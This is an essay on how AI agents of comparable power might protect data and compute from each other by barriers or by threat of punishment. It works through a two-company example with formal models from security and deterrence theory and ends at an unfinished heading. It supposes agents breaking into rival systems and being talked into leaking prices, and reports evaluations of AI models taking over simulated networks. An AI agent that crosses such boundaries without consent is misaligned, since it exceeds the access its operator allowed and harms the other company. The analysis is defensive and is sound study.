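# Deterrence and prevention as ways to keep boundaries between AI agents of comparable power

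## Two ways to keep a boundary, and what makes agents peers

An agent that holds something others want can protect it by prevention or by deterrence. Prevention means putting up barriers, such as walls, passwords or encryption, that make taking the thing harder or impossible. Deterrence means threatening whoever takes it with a loss afterwards. The threat works only if someone would notice the theft and trace it to the thief. Households, shops and states use both, in proportions that depend on what they own and whether they can call the police.

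The same choice arises for AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that pursue a task over many steps and can act on other computers. Suppose two freight companies, Arden and Brook, are each the operator of one AI agent, meaning that each company deploys its agent and holds the account the agent runs on. The agents quote prices, book lorries and plan routes. Each guards a data store of customer records and past prices, and some compute, the rented processor time it uses for planning. The two agents are equally able. Brook's agent would quote better if it could read Arden's prices, and plan faster if it could run its own jobs on Arden's machines. Arden's agent would benefit in the same ways from access to Brook's data and compute.

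### Boundaries and violations

A boundary is the line around what an agent controls: its data, its compute, its accounts and its own operation. Crossing it without the agent's consent is a violation. The concept owes much to the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose essay *acausal normalcy* (2023) defines boundaries as the "approximate causal separation" of regions in physical space or in an abstract space such as cyberspace. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a firewall and a national border. In each case, events on one side have little effect on the other except through a recognised opening.

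In an earlier essay, *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch (2022) makes this precise by dividing the world into the inside of a system, its environment, and a boundary between them. The boundary has a passive part, through which the environment affects the inside (the system's perceptions), and an active part, through which the inside affects the environment (its actions). Critch measures leakage in each direction. Suppose an observer already knows everything about Arden's agent, including what has reached it through its proper inputs. If also knowing the state of Brook's systems would help the observer predict the agent's next step, something is bypassing those inputs. Critch calls this infiltration. Exfiltration is the reverse, where Arden's private records show up in the outside world without having passed through Arden's proper outputs. The separation is perfect when both are zero. Real systems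 always leak a little, as when a data centre's power use reveals how busy it is, so the definition needs the word "approximate".

Crossing a boundary is a violation only when the other side hasn't consented. Critch's example is two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Each opens up by its own decision process, so neither violates the other. Similarly, Arden may offer an interface through which Brook's agent can ask for an available delivery slot. Brook's agent has consent to ask that question, but it commits a violation if it sends a malformed question that tricks the interface into returning the whole price list. Both messages travel over the same wire, so inspecting the wire alone can't show which one had consent.

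The *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), a survey of writing on the idea, gives a version that is handier for computer systems. It splits an agent's boundary into an exclusive ability to observe certain things and an exclusive ability to control certain things, and likens these to read and write permissions on a file. It connects this with the work of Mark Miller, whose object-capability model of security aims to give each process only the permissions it ought to have. In the example, Brook's agent breaches Arden's exclusive ability to observe when it copies the price list, and the exclusive ability to control when it runs jobs on Arden's machines. Arden still has the copied data and may never notice the breach, but can't use the stolen processor time.

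Not every harm crosses a boundary. If Brook's agent undercuts Arden on every route, Arden suffers, but nobody has entered its systems. A commenter on the compilation argued that an AI that ran the whole economy and then stopped maintaining it would respect every human boundary while people died. Not every rule is a boundary either. Chipmonk (2023), who maintains a page on the subject at the online forum LessWrong, repeats Critch's warning that he does not mean just any constraint or social norm. An agreement between Arden and Brook to stay out of each other's home towns would be only a norm, whereas the line around Arden's data store is a boundary because a third party could find it by looking at which systems affect which.

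Critch conjectures that norms of respecting such lines tend to emerge wherever living systems deal with one another, because many parties can easily recognise the lines. He labels this speculation, and in the later essay he strongly suspects that AI systems would not discover and obey such norms automatically. If he is right about that, Arden cannot count on Brook's agent to keep out just because the norm is sensible, and the boundary needs some other protection.

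### What is missing when agents are peers

Agents are peers when they have comparable power, none can dictate terms to the others, and no authority above them reliably enforces rules. Looking at how security works where such an authority exists helps show what peers lack.

In *Computer Security in the Real World*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson argues that real-world security rests on value, locks and punishment, and depends more on police than on locks. Most houses are easy to break into and most shops are easy to steal from, and people live with it. A thief compares the value of what there is to take with the risk of punishment, which Lampson defines as the severity of the punishment times the probability of suffering it. Locks keep out casual intruders by making break-ins harder. They don't have to stop a determined burglar, because the police catch enough burglars to make burglary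 a poor career. After a century of practice, banks can build very secure safe deposit boxes, but the boxes are so expensive and inconvenient that people use them only for things they seldom need and could hardly replace, and keep everything else at home behind an ordinary lock.

Lampson makes an exception for national security, where the stakes are higher and there are no police or courts to punish attackers, so mistakes matter more. He raises this as a complaint, because he thinks the military origins of computer security misled the field into pursuing perfection for ordinary users who didn't need it. For peer agents, though, the military assumption is accurate. They have the same reason as the military to want perfect security, but Lampson's two objections to it still apply. Secure systems are complicated and therefore imperfect, and security gets in the way of other work. An Arden agent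 that sealed off its data store completely could not use it to answer customers.

Without police, Arden's side must itself notice a theft, establish that Brook's agent committed it, and impose a loss using its own resources, perhaps by cutting off shared services or striking back. States are in the same situation, and scholars of international relations call a system with no authority above its members anarchic. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) lists the unequal information in such a system among the things that can undermine deterrence. With no enforcer to investigate, each party has to judge the facts of its own case.

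Arden and Brook are companies and can sue, so the word "reliably" in the definition matters. If a court would probably identify the culprit and award damages, the two agents have an enforcer above them and are not peers in the full sense, however evenly matched. If the agents act in seconds, through rented machines in several countries, and leave traces that no judge could tie to either company, the court does little to protect the data store. Peerhood comes in degrees, and two agents might have an enforcer for some violations but not others.

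Comparable power also matters because a much stronger agent could watch everything its neighbour did and punish it without risk, while the weaker agent could neither keep the stronger one out nor punish it. The compilation's author understands Miller to believe that the danger from AI stems from a gross imbalance of power rather than from anything peculiar to AI. Agents of comparable power can at least both use deterrence and prevention. Both methods still have limits, because each agent may be able to break the other's defences and can retaliate if punished.

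### Denial and punishment

Strategists worked through these two methods during the Cold War, and most later writing uses the political scientist Glenn Snyder's terms. Snyder (1961), in *Deterrence and Defense*, set out to bring deterrence and defence under one theory. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, quotes the distinction between them: deterrence works on the enemy's intentions, while defence reduces the enemy's capability to do damage. A locked door is defence when it stops a burglar who is already pushing at it, and deterrence when a burglar sees it from the street and walks on.

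Deterrence comes in two kinds, which differ in what the would-be attacker fears. Under deterrence by denial, the attacker expects to fail, or to use more resources than success is worth. Under deterrence by punishment, it expects that it might well succeed but would suffer for it afterwards. The word "deterrence" alone usually means deterrence by punishment, and does so from here on. Zilincik and Sweijs (2023), in *Beyond deterrence*, quote Snyder's 1960 definition of denial, in which a state's forces can block an enemy's forces from making territorial gains. They extend the term to frustrating an adversary's military power in any way, including raids that destroy its weapons before it can use them. Between peer agents, such a raid would itself be a violation, so Snyder's narrower sense, a barrier on one's own side of the boundary, suits them better.

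Denial and punishment differ greatly in practice. Denial does not require the defender to know who is attacking. A firewall can block a request from Brook's agent and one from a stranger alike. Denial is also easier to demonstrate, because an army can show its strength in exercises, while a willingness to punish after the fact is hard to show. And denial remains useful even if the other side attacks. Zilincik and Sweijs cite the Himalayan frontier, where India had placed troops in difficult mountain terrain to deny China any gains. China was not deterred, and the two armies clashed in September 1967, but the Chinese forces made no inroads and withdrew. When a threat of punishment fails to deter, the defender loses what it was guarding and must decide whether to carry out a punishment that may hurt it too.

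Yamashita, drawing on a 1959 monograph by Snyder, compares denial and punishment by how likely the defender is to respond and how much damage the response would do to the attacker. With denial, the defender will almost certainly respond, and the damage is low and fairly easy to estimate in advance. With punishment, the damage is high and hard to estimate, but a response is less likely because a defender hesitates to retaliate against someone who can retaliate in turn. This hesitation arises in contests between equals, and it would affect Arden's agent as it did NATO.

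Snyder conceded that nobody can draw a perfectly sharp line between denial and punishment. Troops that block an invasion also kill invaders, and a barrier that takes many resources to break imposes a loss. For agents, a workable test is whether the loss depends on someone identifying the culprit. If Brook's agent uses up a week of processor time trying to break Arden's encryption, the loss counts as denial, because the time is gone whether or not anyone learns who was trying. If the agent loses access to a shared marketplace because someone identified it from Arden's logs, the loss counts as punishment.

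### One inequality for both methods

The two methods fit into a single comparison. A would-be violator holds back when

s·g − c ≤ q·S

Here s is the chance that the barrier fails, g is the gain from a successful violation, and c is the cost of trying. q is the chance that the victim detects the attempt, identifies the agent responsible and punishes it, and S is the loss the punishment inflicts. The left side is the violator's expected gain from an attempt, and the right side is its expected loss from punishment. Barriers lower s or raise c, and deterrence raises q or S. Strict prevention means s = 0, which makes the left side zero or less, so the inequality holds even without punishment.

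Suppose Arden's price list is worth 100 to Brook's agent, an attempt to get it costs 10, and the barrier fails half the time. Suppose also that Arden would catch and punish the agent one time in five, with a penalty of 150. The expected gain is 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 and the expected punishment is 0.2 × 150 = 30, so Brook's agent goes ahead. Arden can change the agent's decision by lowering the expected gain or raising the expected punishment.

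| Arden's position | s | q | Expected gain (s·g − c) | Expected punishment (q·S) | Brook's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.2 | 40 | 30 | violates |
| Stronger barrier | 0.25 | 0.2 | 15 | 30 | holds back |
| Better detection and tracing | 0.5 | 0.3 | 40 | 45 | holds back |

Neither improvement is close to perfect. In the second row the barrier still fails one time in four, and in the third Arden still lets seven intruders in ten go unpunished. These numbers illustrate Lampson's point about ordinary locks and ordinary police. Either method alone would have to be much more reliable. With no punishment, the barrier could fail at most one time in ten. With no barrier (s = 1 and c = 0), Arden would have to punish two violations in every three. Which mixture takes the fewest resources depends on how much each improvement requires.

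Lampson's defensive strategies correspond fairly well to the letters. Isolating a system from everyone, or excluding known bad actors, lowers s. Letting intruders in but confining them to a sandbox mostly lowers g. Auditing and prosecution raise q and S. His remaining strategy, recovering from backups, fits less neatly. It reduces the victim's loss from sabotage, and so also the saboteur's gain, but it doesn't help against a copied price list, because Brook's agent still has the information after the backup is restored.

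This formula resembles an older one in deterrence theory, which Yamashita credits to Alexander George: deterrence is likely to succeed when the aggressor believes that p(C + R) > (1 − p)B, where p is the probability of retaliation, C the aggressor's cost, R the damage it risks and B its benefit. George's version uses a single probability for both outcomes, so the aggressor either meets retaliation or collects the benefit. That may be close enough for an invasion. But a data thief can succeed and be punished later, or fail and go unnoticed, and separate values for s and q allow for both cases.

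The inequality is still a simplification. It covers a single attempt and assumes that Arden punishes failed attempts as readily as successful ones. If Arden punishes only completed thefts, the expected punishment falls to s·q·S, which is 7.5 in the second row of the table and 22.5 in the third, and Brook's agent goes ahead in both. An alarm that also detects failed attempts can therefore deter much more than one that detects only completed thefts.

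All five quantities are the violator's estimates. Lonergan writes that a deterrent threat is only as effective as the adversary perceives it to be. If Arden doubles its logging and Brook's agent never hears of it, the agent's estimate of q stays at 0.2. Lonergan also cites the strategist Thomas Schelling's condition that a threat must come with reassurance, because an agent that expects punishment whatever it does has nothing to lose by violating.

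Finally, the inequality assumes a violator that weighs costs, and whether AI agents do so is an empirical question. The answer matters little for strict prevention, which stops reckless and calculating agents alike. It matters more for a barrier that fails one time in four, which may discourage a calculating agent altogether, but which a reckless agent will try anyway and sometimes get through.

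## How barriers work between equals, and how they fail

Arden can use four main kinds of barrier. Isolation removes routes into its systems, and access control restricts who can use the routes that remain. Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without a key. Verified software comes with a mathematical proof that it behaves only as its specification permits. Each barrier depends on assumptions, and a peer is capable enough to find any that are false.

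### Isolation

An isolated system has no connection through which an outsider could act on it or read from it. The first computer users had this isolation by default. Lampson (2015) recalls in *Perspectives on Security* that they brought their data, controlled the machine and took everything away when they left. From 1963, timesharing put several people on one machine, and security has involved a conflict between isolation and sharing ever since. Each user wants a private machine, but also wants to share data, programs and resources.

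Modern isolation usually comes from a host, the layer underneath a program that controls what the program can reach. An operating system keeps one program out of another's memory, and a hypervisor divides one physical computer into several virtual machines that act like separate computers. A program isolated this way can't be safer than its host. If Arden and Brook rent virtual machines from the same company, a flaw in that company's hypervisor could let either one into the other's machine, no matter what precautions the other takes inside it. An air gap, physical separation with no network link, avoids this dependence on software.

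Even an air gap can fail through a channel that its designer never considered. Lampson names timing, radiation and power use, all of which can carry information out of a machine. Maintenance also opens channels, because somebody has to bring in software updates and take out results, and carrying a disk by hand still moves data in and out, though slowly.

### Access control

Arden cannot cut its data store off from its own agent, which reads prices all day, so it needs rules about who may use the remaining channels. Access control puts a guard at each one. Suppose Brook's agent asks for a free delivery slot. The guard first authenticates the request by checking that it really comes from Brook's agent. It then looks up a policy, which lets Brook's agent read delivery slots and nothing else, so the guard would refuse a request for the price list. Finally, it records the request in a log, which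 may later help Arden detect a violation.

This works if no route bypasses the guard, the guard's code has no flaws and the policy is correct. Lampson trusts the policy least. Programmers write the code once, but every organisation has to configure its own permissions, a dull, never-ending job which is usually left to amateurs. Lampson writes that a configuration is "either … small, or it's wrong", and few are small. Printing from Windows, for example, involves 12 levels of indirection, each with its own security. When strict rules get in the way, people loosen them, usually too much, and nobody notices until there is a disaster.

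A guard also can't stop a requester who has permission. An Arden employee may sell the price list, or a program that Arden installed may secretly serve someone else. Arden's own agent must be able to read every price in order to quote, so if Brook's agent talks it into revealing them, the guard detects only a permitted read. An AI agent that takes requests in plain language is therefore another way in, and it is harder to write a complete policy for conversations than for files.

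### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can recover it. Signing, a related operation, lets others check that a message came from the holder of a key and that nobody altered it on the way. Both work even if Brook's agent has access to the data, so the agent could copy the whole encrypted price list without learning any of the prices.

Encryption is the strongest of the four barriers because a longer key greatly increases an attacker's work but hardly changes Arden's work of encrypting and decrypting. A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so a key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. An attacker who tries them one by one needs about half that many attempts on average, so each added bit doubles the attacker's work.

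A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. If Brook doubles its machines, the time halves, and Arden can restore it by adding one bit. If Brook acquires a million times as many machines, Arden needs twenty more bits. Equal resources therefore don't help the attacker, and even a huge advantage helps it very little.

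Against this kind of search, s (the chance that the barrier fails) is so close to zero that Arden has something like strict prevention. The calculation assumes that Arden picked its key at random and kept it secret, and that no mathematical shortcut beats trying every key. Cryptographers have searched for practical shortcuts in the standard ciphers for decades and found none, but nobody has proved that none exists.

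A longer key does not make the system around the cipher harder to break into. To quote a price, Arden's agent must decrypt it, which puts both the price and the key in the memory of an ordinary computer, behind ordinary isolation and access control. If Brook's agent can get into that computer, for instance by finding a configuration error, it doesn't need to guess the key. Homomorphic encryption, a technique from 2009 for computing on data without decrypting it, would reduce this exposure, but Lampson judged it too slow in 2015. Encryption also doesn't protect some of Arden's other property, because Brook's agent could delete the encrypted list or run its own jobs on Arden's processors without knowing the key.

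### Verified software

All three barriers run on software, and an error in that software can make them fail. Ordinary testing finds errors only for the inputs that someone tries. Verification covers every input by proving that the system can do only what its specification allows. Lampson's example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the rest of a machine. If the proof and its assumptions hold, Brook's agent can study the code for years and will find no input that makes the kernel break its specification.

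Brook's agent would have to look for something the proof leaves out. Suppose Arden's specification allows only Arden's agent to read the price list, but doesn't cover how long the system takes to answer a request. A system that leaked prices through its response times would still meet the specification. A hardware fault could also make the proof irrelevant. Lampson advises keeping the specification simple, since it can be wrong too. He says verifying a whole system is usually too hard. Developers can instead prove a few properties, such as that one program cannot touch another's memory, or ask an outside agency to certify the product. He complains that certification tends to put process ahead of substance.

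Capable AI agents could make verification easier. Writing a proof takes skill, but a program can check one mechanically and reject it if any step doesn't follow. Arden therefore needs to trust the checker and the specification, but not the agent that wrote the proof, and that agent doesn't have to be cleverer than Brook's. Using ability this way favours the defender, because Brook's agent can't undo a correct proof by working harder. But somebody must still decide what to prove, and must repeat much of the work when the software changes. A proof about the kernel also won't correct a permission that an employee set wrongly.

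### An attacker as able as the builder

Most barriers only have to defeat ordinary attackers. Lampson points out that the usual patchwork of firewalls and malware scanners only has to make you a harder target than someone else. That is enough against a thief who will settle for any victim. But Brook's agent specifically wants Arden's price list, so it gains nothing by moving on to a weaker company. As a peer, it can also understand Arden's defences about as well as the agent that designed them, so defences that are merely intricate or obscure give Arden little protection.

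Brook's agent can also choose where to attack, so Arden has to find every gap to keep it out. Suppose Arden has 20 entrances and each has a 95% chance of being secure, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are secure is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Even at 99% each, there is an 18% chance that at least one is open.

Arden can improve its odds by layering barriers. An intruder that must get past three independent barriers, each of which fails half the time, succeeds only one time in eight. But independence is hard to achieve. Three barriers on the same host fail together when the host fails, and an agent that configured all three may have made the same mistake in each.

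### Whether more investment closes the gaps

The attacker's advantage of needing only one gap may shrink as both sides get better at finding gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when attacker and defender both invest more, the extra investment first helps the attacker and eventually helps the defender.

Their model of software starts with a system that contains N vulnerabilities. The attacker spends effort A on looking for them and the defender spends effort D, and each unit of effort finds one vulnerability on average. The attacker can use only those that the defender has missed, so it expects to have

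usable gaps = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

This is the number of vulnerabilities the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defender missed. If there are 100 vulnerabilities and both sides put in equal effort, the result rises and then falls as that effort grows.

| Effort on each side | Attacker finds | Share the defender missed | Expected usable gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
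| 50 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 99 | 99 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 100 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different vulnerabilities, so the attacker can use nearly all of those it finds. The attacker has almost none left to use once the defender has found nearly all the vulnerabilities.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of a land invasion. In their example, the border has ten crossing points, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. Suppose at most one unit of troops can usefully fight at any point. If each side has two units, the defender spreads its force to 0.2 units per point, the attacker masses one unit at each of two points, and 60% of the attacking force gets through. If each side has five units, the defender can place half a unit at every point, and nobody gets through.

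For Brook's agent, however, the number of gaps matters less than whether it has at least one. At an effort of 99, Arden has missed a single vulnerability, and Brook's agent has a 99% chance of having found it. When both sides make equal effort, the chance that Brook's agent has at least one usable gap is 99% or more at every level from 1 to 99, and drops to zero only at 100. Against the invading army, the defender's local advantage closes the border well before every point is at full strength. A software defender has no such margin, so if one gap is enough, Arden has to find every vulnerability.

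The outlook for Arden also depends on the model's assumptions, one of which is that the two sides discover vulnerabilities independently. In their robustness analysis, Garfinkel and Dafoe find that overlap between discoveries favours the defender, and they suggest that optimised tools may overlap more than people do. If Arden's and Brook's agents run on the same AI model, they might find nearly the same vulnerabilities. Equal effort, even at low levels, would then leave Brook few to exploit, provided that Arden makes its repairs before Brook's agent acts. Evidence from before such agents existed suggests less overlap. The paper cites Eric Rescorla's claim that attackers are unlikely to rediscover what defenders find, and describes the most sophisticated study of the question as inconclusive but leaning towards his view.

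The model also assumes that no new vulnerabilities appear during the search. Arden's software and permissions change constantly, so its agent must find flaws faster than Arden introduces them. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this condition for the long run, but it is hard to meet. Lampson lists keeping something secure while it changes among the things nobody knows how to do. The model also covers only a single round. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect several rounds to give much the same pattern but haven't explored this in depth, and a fast agent may need only an hour to exploit a gap.

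Finally, the defender must be able to cover everything. Missile defence probably can't, because interceptors sometimes miss and a ship can carry only so many, so when both sides fire more missiles, more get through. Software defence can, because code has a finite number of flaws and each one stays repaired. It is less clear whether a defender can fully guard against the deception of people, and Garfinkel and Dafoe leave that question to future work. If every misleading message to Arden's agent has some small chance of working, however much Arden has spent on training the agent, then guarding it against deception is more like missile defence than like building a wall.

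In the model, the defender is everyone with an interest in repairing the software, so a company that uses popular software benefits from the work of all its other users. But if Arden and Brook use the same software, a vulnerability that Arden's agent discovers is also a way into Brook's systems. Reporting it to the developer protects both companies, but Arden gives up a possible weapon against Brook.

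### How well AI agents break in

The most detailed measurements of attacking ability come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and instructs a model to take them over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four sub-networks and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and nobody defends it.

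In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeover, by an Anthropic model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results, including some for a second range, Cooling Tower. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported on a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The December run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

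| Reported in 2026 | Simulated network | AI model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
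| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A long chain of obstacles offers less protection than its length suggests. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model with a 96.3% chance of passing each one would finish 30% of the time, and a model with a 98.4% chance would finish 60% of the time. A small gain in reliability per step is enough to explain the doubling between April and May.

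In the summer, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones. The better barriers of a second network, Zero Energy, stopped the same model every time, but they failed in every completed run against the next generation of models. Arden could have protected itself by strengthening its network, but might have had to do so again within months.

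Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the Zero Energy range as having separate corporate, management and research domains, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its architecture. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

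The test was also easier than a contest between peers would be. Help Net Security reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that neither people nor AI agents responded to the intrusions, and that an important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also gave the models more access to the internal network than AISI intended, so we can learn little from the results about getting past an outer barrier. But the router supports the complaint about configuration, because specialists trying to build a network that was hard to enter still left an opening by mistake.

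Irregular, an outside evaluator, was more cautious about the attackers. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but did not find that it could successfully attack fully hardened ones. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, which may explain some of the difference from AISI's result. In the same evaluation, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, up from 51%. This is one set of tests, but it suggests that the ability to break in has recently grown faster than the ability to do so unnoticed. That is consistent with NCSC official Peter Haigh's statement, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the December result is no evidence that a model could evade a capable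 security team.

The costs affect the inequality in the previous section. Suppose Arden's price list is worth $10,000 to Brook, an attempt costs $168, and Brook fears no punishment. An attempt is then worthwhile if the barrier fails more than about 1.7% of the time. A barrier that failed 3% of the time would stop almost any single attempt, but if Arden didn't react to failed attempts, Brook's agent could keep trying and would get through after 33 tries on average, at a cost of about $5,600.

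Arden can't expect to keep such tools to itself. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of them only 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in July 2026. But Arden can use the same models on its own systems. AI models helped AISI find configuration errors in its own cloud infrastructure, and the methods with more human involvement gave more conclusive results. The models in the ranges, by contrast, attacked without human help.

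### What isolation costs

Arden could respond by disconnecting, which would leave Brook's agent very little to attack, but Arden would then lose all the benefits of the connection. Suppose both companies send half-empty lorries along the same roads. They could save fuel by sharing loads, but only if their agents exchange dates, routes and free space, and every exchange uses a channel that a violator could misuse.

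If sharing loads saves Arden 50 a week, and the link creates a 10% weekly chance of a theft that would cost it 200, the expected loss is 20 a week and Arden gains 30 by keeping the link open. A barrier that prevented theft by cutting the link would therefore leave Arden worse off than one that kept the link open and let some thefts through, unless the weekly chance of theft rose above 25%.

In practice, people have mostly chosen to connect. Lampson lists sharing as the winner over isolation and convenience as the winner over security, referring to what people deployed rather than what was wiser. He thinks engineers know how to secure something simple very well, and how to protect something complex by isolating it and sanitizing its inputs. Arden could keep the price list on a small separate system and give Brook's agent an interface that accepts only a few fixed questions about dates and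 free space. A narrower interface is easier to check, but the two agents can arrange less through it. If Brook's agent thought of a better deal that Arden hadn't foreseen, such as sharing a warehouse, it couldn't propose it through the interface.

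## When two equals can leave their border open

A narrow interface protects Arden and Brook, but they lose every deal that its questions don't cover. They could avoid that loss, and save what they spend on barriers, if each could trust the other to stay out of an unguarded system. In *Peace and War in Territorial Disputes* (2004), the economist Grossman worked out when two equally strong states can trust each other in this way. He wanted to explain why states sometimes fight over land although war wastes both sides' resources, and why they usually fortify the border even after settling peacefully.

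His answer is that both states must gain more from a settlement than from war, and each state's promise not to attack must be credible, meaning that the state would gain nothing by breaking it. Fortifications use up resources, but they can make a promise credible when it otherwise wouldn't be.

This fits Arden and Brook best when they divide something that only one of them can use at a time. Suppose they jointly rent a computer cluster, and sole use of it is worth V to either company. They can split the cluster, or each agent can try to lock the other out and take all of it.

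### What a fight would cost

Grossman starts with what each side would expect from a fight if they reached no settlement. He uses a contest-success function, a formula that turns the resources each side spends on fighting into its chance of winning. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, compare such formulas to the production functions of ordinary economics, except that here the inputs work against each other. Grossman's formula is

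chance that side 1 wins = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the two sides' spending. If Arden spends three times as much as Brook, it wins three times in four.

Each extra unit of spending raises Arden's chance of winning by less than the one before. Arden therefore stops when one more unit would add only one unit to its expected winnings, which happens when V·R₂ / (R₁ + R₂)² = 1. Brook makes the same calculation, so both spend the same amount R, and the equation becomes V / (4R) = 1, or R = V/4. Each side wins half the time and expects a net gain of V/2 − V/4 = V/4.

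The fight uses up half the cluster's value. Splitting the cluster evenly without a fight would give each company V/2, so both prefer to share. But one of them might still agree to share and then attack.

### When an open border holds

After a settlement, an attacker faces whatever fortifications the other side has already built, plus a counterattack that the other side mounts in response. Grossman gives each kind of spending its own effectiveness:

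chance that the attack succeeds = θA / (θA + φF + γC)

A is the attacker's spending, F is the defender's spending on fortifications, and C is the defender's spending on a counterattack. θ, φ and γ measure how effective each unit of A, F and C is in the fight. Grossman assumes that θ is the largest, so attacking has an advantage over both defending and counterattacking. For example, if θ = 1 and γ = 0.5, an unfortified defender must spend twice as much as the attacker to have an even chance.

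An open border has no fortifications, so F = 0. Suppose Brook's agent breaks the agreement and Arden's agent counterattacks.

1. Each side again spends until one more unit adds only one unit of expected winnings. For the attacker this means V·θγC / (θA + γC)² = 1, and for the defender V·θγA / (θA + γC)² = 1. Both can be true only if A = C, so the two sides spend the same amount.
2. With equal spending, the attack succeeds with probability p = θ / (θ + γ).
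3. Solving for the amount gives A = p(1 − p)V. The attacker therefore expects pV − p(1 − p)V = p²V.
4. Brook's agent already has V/2 under an even split. Its promise is credible if p²V is no more than V/2, so p can be at most 1/√2, or about 0.707. In terms of effectiveness, γ/θ must be at least √2 − 1, or about 0.414.

An uneven split doesn't relax the condition. Each agent needs at least a share p² of the cluster to keep its promise, and two such shares fit only if 2p² is at most 1.

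An open border is thus possible even when attacking has a large advantage. At γ = 0.5, Brook's attack would succeed two times in three but use up 0.22V, leaving an expected 0.44V, which is less than the 0.5V Brook already has. At γ = 0.3, the attack would succeed 77% of the time and leave an expected 0.59V, so Brook's agent would attack.

Even at γ = 0.5, Brook holds back only because a defeated attacker also loses its own half. If Brook could keep its half after a failed attack, it would be fighting only for Arden's half, and the same steps would give it an expected gain of p²V/2. This is above zero however effective the counterattack is, so no open border would hold. By the earlier test, the threat of losing its own half is deterrence by punishment, because Arden must know who attacked before it can take that agent's share. The counterattack also works as denial, but denial alone would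 not stop Brook from attacking.

Meeting the threshold makes an open border possible but does not guarantee it. Grossman notes that other outcomes are also consistent with both sides' interests, and he presumes that exchanging promises leads the two states to settle on the peaceful one.

### When the border needs fortifications

If the counterattack is too weak, fortifications can take its place. An attacker facing only a fortification does best by spending until θA + φF = √(θVφF). Its expected payoff is then (1 − √x)²V, where x = φF / (θV) measures the strength of the fortification relative to attack. For an even split to hold, this payoff must not exceed V/2, so √x must be at least 1 − 1/√2 and x at least about 0.086. Each side must therefore spend

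F = 0.086 × θV/φ

Peace must also be better than war for each side. In peace, each side has V/2 minus its fortification, F. It would expect V/4 from war, so F must be less than V/4. This holds only if φ/θ exceeds (2 − √2)², or about 0.343. The table gives three cases with θ = 1.

| γ | φ | Attacker's expected payoff at an open border | Fortification each side would need | Outcome | Each side ends with |
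|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | any below 1 | 0.44V | none | open border | 0.50V |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.59V | 0.17V | fortified border | 0.33V |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.59V | 0.29V | no peaceful settlement | 0.25V expected |

In the last row, two fortified neighbours would keep only 0.21V each, so they would do better to fight.

Arden's fortifications in the second row are weak. If Brook's agent attacked, it would spend 0.21V and get through 71% of the time. The fortifications still deter the attack, because the spending and the risk of losing Brook's own half cancel the expected gain. If a defeated attacker could keep its half, Arden would have to spend V to deter the attack, nearly six times as much as in the second row.

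A barrier that works even when the attacker has nothing to lose must stop an agent with no share of the cluster. In Grossman's model, such an agent gives up only when φF reaches θV, so the barrier must use resources worth at least θV/φ. This is more than V whenever φ is below θ. At φ = 0.5, Arden would use resources worth 2V to protect a cluster worth V. A barrier strong enough to stop attack however the cluster is divided is therefore always a waste in this model.

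That conclusion depends on attack being more effective than fortification, which Grossman assumes throughout. With encryption, fortification is far more effective than attack, since using a longer key takes the defender almost no extra effort. If φ were a hundred times θ, the same complete protection would require only one hundredth of V, and Arden wouldn't need to make threats.

### Repeated fights, ageing barriers and unequal agents

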